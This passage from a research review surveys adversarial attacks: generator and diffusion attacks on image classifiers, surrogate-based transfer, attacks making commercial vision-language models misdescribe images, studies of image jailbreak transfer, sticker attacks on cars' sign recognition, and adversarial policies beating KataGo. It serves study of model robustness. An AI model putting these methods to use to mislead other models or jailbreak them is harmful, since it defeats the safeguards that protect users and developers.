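The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If computing gradients triples the computation needed for training, the generator breaks even only after about 227,000 images. With 1,000 single-label generators, each trained for 120,000 steps of 32 images, the break-even point is about 32 million images. Compared with Carlini and Wagner's attack, at 200,000 gradient calculations per image, a generator breaks even after about 45 images. The count restarts whenever the attacker has to retrain for a new target.

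Someone who wants a few hundred adversarial images is therefore better off with projected gradient descent. A generator makes more sense when the input changes constantly, as in live video, or when a developer needs huge numbers of adversarial images for adversarial training. Poursaeed and colleagues' generator took 0.28 milliseconds per image. Han and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on their generator's images, which raised its accuracy under a strong iterative attack from 10.6% to 81.1%. However, they computed the attack on the original classifier, and an attacker with the retrained weights would probably reduce the accuracy further.

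### Changing the content instead of adding noise

Unrestricted attacks drop the limit on how much each pixel may change, and alter shapes, textures or colours. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) gives two reasons for using them. The limit is a crude measure of what people notice, and most adversarial training prepares networks for attacks that stay within it. Many recent unrestricted attacks use diffusion models, image generators that start from noise and remove it in many small steps. The attack in *ScoreAdv* (2025) follows these steps, and at each one also moves the unfinished picture along the target network's gradient towards the chosen label. Other attacks convert a photograph into the diffusion model's compressed internal representation, search for a small change there and convert the result back. Such a change can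 redraw an edge or a whole background. The same techniques also have protective uses, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses diffusion to stop vision-language models from working out where a photograph was taken.

These attacks generally use a ready-made diffusion model and run a new search for each image, so they lose the speed that made generators attractive. In exchange, they are meant to produce more realistic images. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested this for three diffusion attacks by asking 50 people per attack to rate real and altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 hardened by adversarial training.

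| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, altered images | Mean rating, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if the two ratings differed by no more than 0.2, and no attack came close. AdvPP was the hardest to notice but rarely fooled the target. ACA often produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals. A hardened target probably forces larger changes, so the same attacks might be less noticeable on an ordinary network. Still, AdvGAN, which added small amounts of noise, passed a realism test in 2018, though the test was easier and the network was undefended. It is not clear that dropping the pixel limit has made attacks harder to see.

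### What replaced the early designs

The more successful successors to AdvGAN changed what the generator is trained to disrupt. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared seven generative attacks on the same 1,000 images and 13 targets, allowing each pixel to change by up to 16 brightness levels. The best was LTP, whose generator is trained to push the classifier's internal features as far as possible from those of the original image, regardless of the final label. It succeeded on 99.6% of images on ResNet-50, the benchmark's usual surrogate, the same rate as a basic iterative attack, and averaged 75.1% across all the targets. GE-AdvGAN, a later version of AdvGAN, averaged 52.2%, and DiffAttack 48.2%.

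Newer designs have not beaten LTP in every test. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) trains a generator to disrupt features that vision transformers have learned from unlabelled images. It averaged 58.5% in the benchmark, but beat LTP by 46.9% to 26.0% against a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean up each image. LTP and similar generators often put the same circular texture on very different images. *NAT* (2025) produces more varied patterns by training a separate generator to disrupt each of many individual neurons, but this requires more training. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) applies a reusable attack model to detectors of AI-made images. After training on images from one image generator, the model could usually get images from other generators past the detector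 too, so it seems to learn the detector's weaknesses more than the quirks of its training images.

Networks hardened against attack remain the main obstacle. When Wang and colleagues required a particular wrong label, the three generators they tested succeeded at most 0.2% of the time against an adversarially trained network. The generators scored 38–46% when any wrong label counted, but that score includes mistakes the network would have made on the unaltered images. The basic iterative attack scored 39.7% on the same network, and most of these successes are probably the network's own errors.

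Generators also adapt poorly to a new limit on how much they may change an image. Han and colleagues scaled their generator's output on CIFAR-10 and found that the attack succeeded most often at a typical change of 10 to 12 brightness levels, then slightly less often at larger changes. An iterative search could use a higher limit to find a better change, whereas scaling only magnifies the one the generator has already learned.

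A generator can be much less effective against classifiers it wasn't trained to attack. One of Baluja and Fischer's MNIST generators succeeded 82.5% of the time on the classifier it was trained against, but only 15.7% of the time on a classifier with the same design and training data but different random initial weights.

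## Whether adversarial images work on other networks and in the physical world

A drop that large is a problem for attackers who can't inspect the target network, because they have to attack a surrogate and hope that the image transfers. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the share of adversarial examples that transfer varies "from a few percent to almost 100%", depending on the two networks and the data.

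### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained surrogates for targets that returned only a label. Their main target was a handwritten-digit classifier on the servers of MetaMind, a company that automatically trained networks on its customers' data. The researchers uploaded the MNIST training images, but MetaMind's software selected the network's design and kept its weights hidden.

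The attacker needs a few images to start with. Papernot and colleagues used 150 digits from MNIST's test set in one run and 100 that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad in another. The target labels these images, and the attacker trains a surrogate on the labels. So few images are not enough to learn from, and queries made of random noise taught the surrogate nothing. The attacker therefore makes new images by altering the old ones:

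*x*′ = *x* + λ · sign(∇*F*(*x*))

Here *F* is the surrogate's output for the label that the target gave, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. The formula is nearly the same as the fast gradient sign method, but the attacker uses it to choose informative queries. It moves each image in a direction that changes the surrogate's answer quickly, and the target's label for the new image shows whether the target's answer changes there too. The attacker adds the new images to the old ones, retrains the surrogate and repeats. The collection doubles every round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

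The surrogate that started from MNIST images reached 81.2% accuracy and the one that started from trackpad drawings reached 67.0%, compared with 94.97% for the target. Even so, fast gradient sign images with a budget of 0.3 made the target misclassify 84.24% of digits using the MNIST-based surrogate and 78.72% using the other. The surrogate's design also made little difference. The attacker seems to need only a rough copy of the target's boundaries between labels.

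Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on digit classifiers they had trained through Amazon's and Google's online services. This time the surrogate was a logistic regression, a linear model. After 800 queries, the Amazon classifier misclassified 96.19% of the altered digits and the Google one 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to other kinds of classifier, including decision trees, which have no gradients.

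These conditions favoured the attacker. Digits are small images with only ten possible labels. The allowed change of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 is also large, at about 77 of 255 brightness levels, nearly five times the limit of 16 often used in later work on photographs. With the same allowed change, the attack succeeded 64–69% of the time against a classifier of 43 kinds of German traffic sign that Papernot and colleagues trained on their own machine.

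Attackers can also use a surrogate to get around defences that hide the gradient. Defensive distillation makes the target's gradients very small near ordinary images. The fast gradient sign method failed when Papernot and colleagues ran it directly on the defended network, but it succeeded when they ran it on a surrogate, which copies the target's labels without copying its small gradients. Adversarial training with large changes was a much better defence. When the target had trained on changes of 0.3, attacks of that size from a surrogate succeeded only 1.31% of the time.

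### Attacking several networks at once

An attacker who wants to avoid thousands of queries can build adversarial images on networks that are already public. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested this with five well-known ImageNet classifiers in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. When images were built on one network to cause any wrong label (an untargeted attack), the other networks classified only 5–39% of them correctly. Images built to produce a label chosen by the attacker (a targeted attack) always did so on the original network, but only 0–4% of the time on another.

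Liu and colleagues looked for the reason by plotting each network's labels on a flat slice through the space of possible images, with the original photograph at the centre. The region where a network gave the correct label had much the same outline in all five networks. An image that left this region on one network therefore usually left it on the others, which is enough for an untargeted attack. Further from the photograph, the networks gave different wrong labels. Each slice also contained at most 21 of the 1,000 labels, so a targeted attack that moves in only one direction will probably never reach its target label.

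The gradients of the five networks were almost at right angles to one another. This fits poorly with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn similar weights. On ImageNet, the networks seem to have similar decision boundaries even though their gradients differ.

To make a chosen label transfer, Liu and colleagues attacked several surrogates together. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that surrogate *i* gives to the chosen label, the attacker changes the image to minimise

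−log((*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ) / *k*)

If a change completely fools one of four surrogates and has no effect on the rest, the average is only 0.25. The loss reaches zero only when the change fools all four, and such a change is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one network. The fifth network, which the attack had not used, now gave the chosen label 11–46% of the time. Untargeted attacks on four surrogates reduced the fifth network's accuracy to 0–6%.

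The targeted images differed a lot from the originals, by about 30 brightness levels in a typical pixel, and the untargeted ones differed by about 17. Untargeted images with a typical change below 2 levels still fooled the network they were built on, but worked poorly on other networks. An attacker without access to the target network therefore can't rely on the barely visible changes that work against a known network.

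Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial classification service whose network, training data and list of labels they did not know. Of the targeted images built on four surrogates, 76% received labels unrelated to what they showed, and 18% received a label close to the intended one. With a single surrogate, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged by eye which labels counted as close.

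### Commercial models that describe pictures

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text. It usually has an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a small connecting network, which converts the embeddings into a form the language model can use. Many developers build on CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Anyone can download CLIP, so it is a convenient surrogate for attackers even when the target's own encoder is secret.

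Adversarial images built on ordinary classifiers have some effect on commercial models. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports tests on five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using three ImageNet classifiers as surrogates. The commercial models classified 79.2% of the unaltered pictures correctly. The best earlier attack reduced this to 56.8%, while a basic attack from 2018 reduced it only to 74.7%.

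Attacks on CLIP are more ambitious, because they are meant to make the model describe a different scene. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which starts with a photograph and a second picture whose content the attacker wants the model to report. At each step, the program enlarges a random crop of the photograph and adjusts its pixels to bring its embedding closer to that of the second picture on three versions of CLIP. Without the cropping, the altered photograph matched the second picture more closely on those three versions but transferred worst of all to other models. Random crops probably force the attack to put detail that other encoders can also recognise into many parts of the photograph.

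To score an attack, Li and colleagues had the commercial model describe the altered photograph and the second picture. A language model then rated how similar the two descriptions were, and any rating above 0.3 counted as a success. The results depended heavily on the target and on how far each pixel could change:

| Largest change, in brightness levels | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
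| 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

A year later, M-Attack was much less effective against newer models, but better attacks had appeared. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured average success rates on ten commercial models of 36.2% for M-Attack and 77.1% for their own O-Attack, with the same three surrogates. O-Attack raised the rate from 29.1% to 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and from 42.8% to 81.6% on Claude 4.6, so Claude models no longer stand out as hard targets.

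Earlier attacks matched only CLIP's final output. O-Attack matches several of CLIP's late layers, randomly switches off parts of the surrogates and penalises changes that work much better on one surrogate than on another. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, also vary the photograph's brightness and colour balance during the search. These additions stop the attack from fitting the surrogates too closely.

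Giving the target model more time to reason does little to protect it. Li and colleagues' attack succeeded 94% of the time on o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Nie and colleagues found that extra reasoning sometimes strengthened the attack. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning happens only in text, after the image encoder has misread the picture.

The headline rates are high in large part because the scoring is lenient. Li and colleagues also labelled each of the second pictures by hand with keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's descriptions contained at least one keyword for 82% of the altered photographs, but every keyword for only 13%. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) raises the required similarity from 0.3 to 0.8. At that threshold, M-Attack succeeds on 22.4% of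 images on GPT-4o and 2.1% on GPT-5.4, while the paper's own attack succeeds on 54.3% and 17.7%. These attacks can often make a model mention some element of the wrong scene, but they much less often make it describe that scene accurately.

Untargeted attacks have a similar problem, because the measured success rate depends on how the researcher questions the model. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026), the strongest attack succeeded on GPT-4o 57% of the time when the model had to answer yes or no to whether the picture showed the true object, and 75% of the time when the question was open-ended. On Qwen2-VL, an open model, the attack succeeded more often with the yes-or-no question (91%) than with the open-ended one (81%).

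An attack is also more likely to work when the target's encoder closely resembles the surrogate. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) describes an attack on AI agents that are supposed to keep to a price limit. It succeeded 82% of the time when the target used a CLIP encoder and 52% with EVA-CLIP, a close relative. Against SigLIP and InternViT, which are less closely related, it succeeded 45% and 39% of the time. These figures, which the paper treats as preliminary, suggest that keeping the encoder secret protects a commercial model only partly, and less if its developer started from CLIP.

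### Why image jailbreaks have transferred so badly

The results are very different when the attacker wants a jailbreak. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models. They used gradients to find an image that made a model likely to give harmful answers to a set of harmful requests. They used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how harmful and useful the answers were.

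The attack jailbroke every model it was run on in fewer than 500 steps, but an image made for one model failed on all the others, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. Liu and colleagues had gotten images to transfer by attacking several models at once. Here, images made by attacking eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still failed on every model outside the group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, so using eight apparently constrains the search very little.

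Schaeffer and colleagues then tried targets that were almost copies of the attacked model. Some had started from identical weights and trained on the same data plus some more. On these, the image raised the score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. On a later version of the attacked model, which had made three passes through the training data instead of one, the image raised the score only from 30% to about 40%. Attacking eight near-copies together produced strong transfer to a ninth. But there was no transfer to a model that differed only in that its connecting network had first been trained separately.

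That exception points to the connecting network, and *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea into an explanation. The paper distinguishes changes to a network's input from changes to the numbers inside it. Suppose that two networks compute exactly the same function, but one stores its internal numbers in a rotated form. Any change to the input then has the same effect on both networks' outputs. A change made directly to the internal numbers doesn't transfer in this way, because the same direction has an unrelated meaning in the other network.

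If the rotation is random, the share of the effect that carries over averages zero, and its typical size is about √(2/(π*H*)), where *H* is the number of internal dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions that is roughly 0.012, so a change keeps about 1% of its strength, and half the time it has the opposite of the intended effect. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, but their experiments on image classifiers fit the prediction. Attacks on the pixels transferred between ten copies of a classifier trained from different random starts, but attacks on the internal layers mostly did not.

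Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture affects the language model like an internal change, even though it is an input and changes to inputs should transfer, because it arrives as numbers from a connecting network that every developer trains differently. They found that no two of the models they compared represented pictures similarly at that point. When they skipped the encoder and the connecting network and optimised the numbers that enter the language model, the jailbreaks did transfer. Text jailbreaks also transferred between these models, although unevenly.

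This helps explain why M-Attack and O-Attack succeed. They change what the picture appears to show, and developers train the connecting network to pass on that kind of information. A jailbreak image, by contrast, has to trigger an unintended reaction in the language model, which depends on details that differ between models. Safety training also doesn't teach a model to refuse to describe a market scene. The scoring widens the gap further because one correct detail can count as a successful description, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues used a judge to check whether answers would help someone do harm.

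Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they don't claim transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and they had too little computing power to try more sophisticated searches. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports images that each jailbreak several models, though the results vary a good deal between combinations of models.

Jailbreaks that combine pictures and text in other ways already work on commercial models. *PHANTOM* (2026) tests a fixed set of them on nine open and six closed models. The BAP attack succeeded in 30–50% of cases across the models. The MML attack worked on almost all the models, but not on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were particularly vulnerable to a different attack. Some of these attacks put readable text or diagrams in the picture, which any good image encoder will pass on to the language model.

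### Photographs of real objects

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can give the target network an image file. An attacker who alters a physical object controls only its surface. The distance, angle, light and camera then change every pixel before the image reaches the network, which may destroy a finely tuned pattern.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues printed stop signs with adversarial changes from standard gradient attacks and photographed them from different distances and angles. The networks they tested still got most of the pictures right. Lu and colleagues concluded that a moving car would misread such a sign only within a small range of distances, and would soon read it correctly.

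Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) answered with a method called expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. It builds the changes of viewpoint into the search. Write *t* for a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of size, a shift in lighting or some camera noise. The attacker looks for an altered object *x*′ that maximises

E[log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*′))]

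where *P* is the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen label *y*, and E is the average over the random transformations. The attacker also keeps the average difference between *t*(*x*′) and *t*(*x*) below a limit, so the budget applies to what a viewer would see. In practice, each step draws a few transformations at random, computes the gradient through each one, averages the results and adjusts the object.

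To see why averaging helps, suppose that the attacker must lower the score for the correct label by 2 to change the answer. One pattern lowers it by 5 from the front but has no effect from the side, while a second lowers it by 3 from both angles. An ordinary attack computed from the front would choose the first pattern, which fails from the side. Averaging picks the second, because its average effect is 3, compared with 2.5 for the first. The logarithm also favors the second pattern, because once the classifier is nearly certain of the chosen label from the front, making it more certain adds almost nothing.

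For a three-dimensional object, the transformations include a simulated camera moving around it. Athalye and colleagues optimised the surface colours of a model turtle, printed it in 3D and took 100 photographs. An ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle, as intended, in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. A printed baseball was labelled an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10. This refutes the general claim that a change of viewpoint defeats adversarial objects. However, Athalye and colleagues had the classifier's weights, and the turtle filled much of each photograph, unlike a road sign 50 metres away.

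Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tested altered road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017). They optimised the changes over photographs of a real sign from different distances and angles, confined them to sticker-shaped areas and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. Their classifier labelled a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph of a stationary test and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

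Lu and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that this test still didn't match the problem a car faces. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped the sign out of each frame and resized it before classifying it, which removes most of the effect of distance. A car needs a detector, a network that both finds the sign in the whole scene and identifies it. Two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still recognised the stickered signs.

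Eykholt and colleagues overcame that objection in less than a year. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), they made the detector YOLO miss a stop sign outdoors in 72.5% of video frames with a full-size poster and 63.5% with stickers. They again had the weights of the network they were attacking, so these results don't show whether the same stickers would fool an unknown detector in someone's car.

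### Tests on production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They chose three attacks that had already transferred between research detectors in physical tests, including the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues. All three are designed to hide a sign from the detector. None of the original teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and checked that they still worked on the surrogate detectors.

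Wang and colleagues drove each car past the altered signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in bright sunshine. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which makes five pairings of car and sign. They tested each pairing with three attacks and two surrogate detectors, for a total of 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times. In 28 combinations, the car displayed the sign correctly every time. In the other two, both involving stop signs on the same car, the attack succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers.

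Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous because it counts every car sold under five brands, one of which they did not test, and assumes that one model represents its whole brand. The tests show that an attack's success rate on research detectors is a poor predictor of whether it will work on a particular car. The attack with the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success on an unnamed commercial model. The sticker attack, with a published rate of only 18.9%, was one of the two that worked.

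Part of the explanation lies outside the neural network. Wang and colleagues showed each car an unaltered sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Their software stores a sign and its position until the car has passed it, a design Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization.

This makes hiding a sign much harder, because a single correct detection on the way defeats the attack. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability 0.9. Most papers would report a success rate of 90%, but the chance of hiding the sign all the way is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Successive video frames are not independent, so the true figure would differ. When Wang and colleagues rescored published attacks this way, some with claimed success rates of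 about 50–90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

Remembering signs can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without this memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the only car that any attack fooled does remember signs. Failure to transfer probably explains much of the rest, since carmakers' detectors may differ from the two surrogates in design and training data. The car that missed the stop signs still resisted every attack on speed-limit signs.

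The same memory helps an attacker who wants a car to see a sign that isn't there. If the car had ten independent chances to detect a fake sign, each with a 10% success rate, it would detect the sign at least once about 65% of the time and then remember it. Wang and colleagues calculated that making such a system see a fake sign should be at least as easy as hiding a real one, and often far easier, but their road tests covered only hidden signs.

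## Game-playing agents trained to beat one opponent

In a game, an attacker can play against the target and lead it into situations it handles badly, using only legal moves. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. An adversarial policy is one that an attacker trains only to beat a particular target, whose weights stay frozen.

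The attacker learns by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a reward and adjusts its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. Suppose the game is in state *s*, the attacker takes action *a* and the target takes action *b*. The rules give the probability *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*) of each possible next state *s*′. A frozen target always chooses *b* with the same probabilities π(*b* | *s*), so from the attacker's side the next state has probability

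*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ π(*b* | *s*) · *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*)

where the sum runs over the target's possible actions. The target is now just part of the environment, like gravity, and the attacker has an ordinary one-player learning problem. It doesn't need the target's weights or gradients, only the chance to play against it many times. Researchers train prompt-writing models against fixed chatbots in much the same way.

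### Simulated wrestling and football

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that compete in sumo wrestling, penalty shootouts and a blocking game. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The targets had learned by self-play against older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or draw.

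In the blocking game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by fixing that part of the runner's input at a typical starting position. This raised the normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but the blinded runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time. The attack therefore worked through what the runner observed, since a blocker that was simply good at blocking would have stopped a blinded runner more easily. Strange behaviour alone was not enough to win, as opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time in this game.

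The attack was less reliable in sumo, where a wrestler that falls over loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of three targets fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of bouts, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of bouts against the other two, less than normal opponents did. It did much worse still when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because a four-legged attacker controls only 15 of the numbers its target observes, compared with 24 for a humanoid. A four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple.

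Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%. A new adversarial blocker then beat the retrained runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original. It won by physically tripping the runner, which gave Gleave and colleagues some hope that repeated retraining would eventually remove the attacks that work by confusing the opponent.

### The attack on KataGo

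These robots were well below human ability, so poor training might have explained their weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates who will win. A search program uses both to look ahead, and its effort per move is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than 128 visits per move.

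The attacker began with random weights and played against a frozen KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It also searched ahead, but whenever the search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to pick a likely reply instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the attacker would. To do this, the attacker must be able to run the network on any position, but it doesn't need to see the weights. It would have learned little from losing every game to a strong opponent, so training started against an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to one with more search, up to 131,072 visits.

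The first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while behind on points, and won 99.9% of games against the version without search. Its training took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked the attack by preventing KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer affect the result. The attacker then lost every game, so the researchers trained another against the patched program.

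The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. Against the unpatched program, it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. More search helps KataGo, but slowly. In five positions from games it had lost at one million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

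Training this attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and a later estimate was 10%. An earlier version, trained with about half as much computation, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

The attack exploits KataGo's blind spot for groups of stones that form a ring. The attacker places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In a game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, a player with only a few months' experience might have found a move that saved the ring.

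The attacker beats KataGo but is otherwise a poor player. A novice among the authors beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked around 17 kyu, which is beginner level. It can't simply be a stronger player than KataGo, because it loses to ordinary amateurs and KataGo beats professionals.

People can also carry out the attack by hand. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 out of 15 against the strongest bot on the server, a version of KataGo that the team had no part in. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine free stones, though a professional given that advantage would almost never lose. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, at 100,000 visits. The trained attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, probably because its search kept predicting KataGo's replies, whereas a person could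 adapt the plan to a different opponent.

### Three attempts to harden Go programs

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from ring positions. Within months the original attacker had almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo with more of this training, and tried two other defences. They trained new attackers against every hardened program:

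| Hardened program | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training, as share of program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger rings | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
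| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained original | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack was the only new one that did not use rings. In it, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this. The exchange would not have helped KataGo even without that rule. After Wu added positions from the first two attacks in the table to the practice games, those attacks' win rates fell to 0% and 3%. The attack with larger rings then beat the updated program. It started from an earlier attacker and needed 293 more processor-days, less than 1% of what KataGo had used.

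For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. This tested the hope Gleave and colleagues had expressed. In each round KataGo soon beat the current attacker more than 95% of the time, given enough search, but after nine rounds the next attacker still won often. The defence helped against some attackers when KataGo searched more. When its search rose from 512 to 4,096 visits, the separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games, and another attacker's win rate fell from 91% to 5%.

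Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 processor-days and training the attackers took 5,114. Learning to block known attacks therefore takes far less compute than finding enough attacks to train on. A faster search would help, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one for other multi-agent systems that finds situations that defeat a fixed agent without training an attacker.

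The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The one that Tseng and colleagues trained reached the level of top professionals when it used a lot of search. The original attacker beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without retraining, and the retrained attacker usually won. In one position that Black was winning, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 80%. When the researchers changed a single stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

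Convolution is evidently not the cause, or not the only one. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two designs, and Tseng and colleagues describe the result as more robust on ring positions but still vulnerable. The 467% in the table mostly reflects how little training the transformer had, rather than the strength of the defence. Retraining the attacker took 409 processor-days, and training the transformer took 563.

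A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could fix, or an endless supply of weaknesses. The answer so far is somewhere in between. Nearly all the later attacks use rings, so this looks more like one weakness than many unrelated ones, but nine rounds of training did not fix every variation of it.

### Average skill and worst-case reliability

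People often cite KataGo as proof that superhuman average skill does not guarantee worst-case reliability, and one counterexample is enough to prove that. Suppose ring positions decide one ordinary game in 10,000 and a program loses all of those games. Its overall win rate falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is too little for any rating to detect, but an attacker who can create such a position in every game will always beat it.

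Any player might have habits that an opponent could exploit after practising against a frozen copy for a million games, as KataGo's attacker did. No human champion has faced such a test. Tseng and colleagues' definition of "human robustness" partly addresses this. A program fails their standard if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at well-chosen moments but without hindsight, would consistently get a much better result. Every hardened program failed, because amateurs can defend against these attacks virtually every time. KataGo's weaknesses are therefore surprising even if every player has some, because much worse players don't have these ones.

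Improving a program's average play can evidently raise or lower its risk of losing to an attacker, depending on how the improvement is made. Programs that searched more lost less often to nearly every attacker. In one comparison, however, extra training made both the transformer and a small convolutional network stronger overall but more vulnerable to the original attacker.

It is less certain how far this extends beyond Go. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go programs should be easy to defend, since an attacker has only a few hundred legal moves and the program is trained only to beat opponents. But Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, and the way the programs learn gives some reason to think so.

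### What is special to self-play

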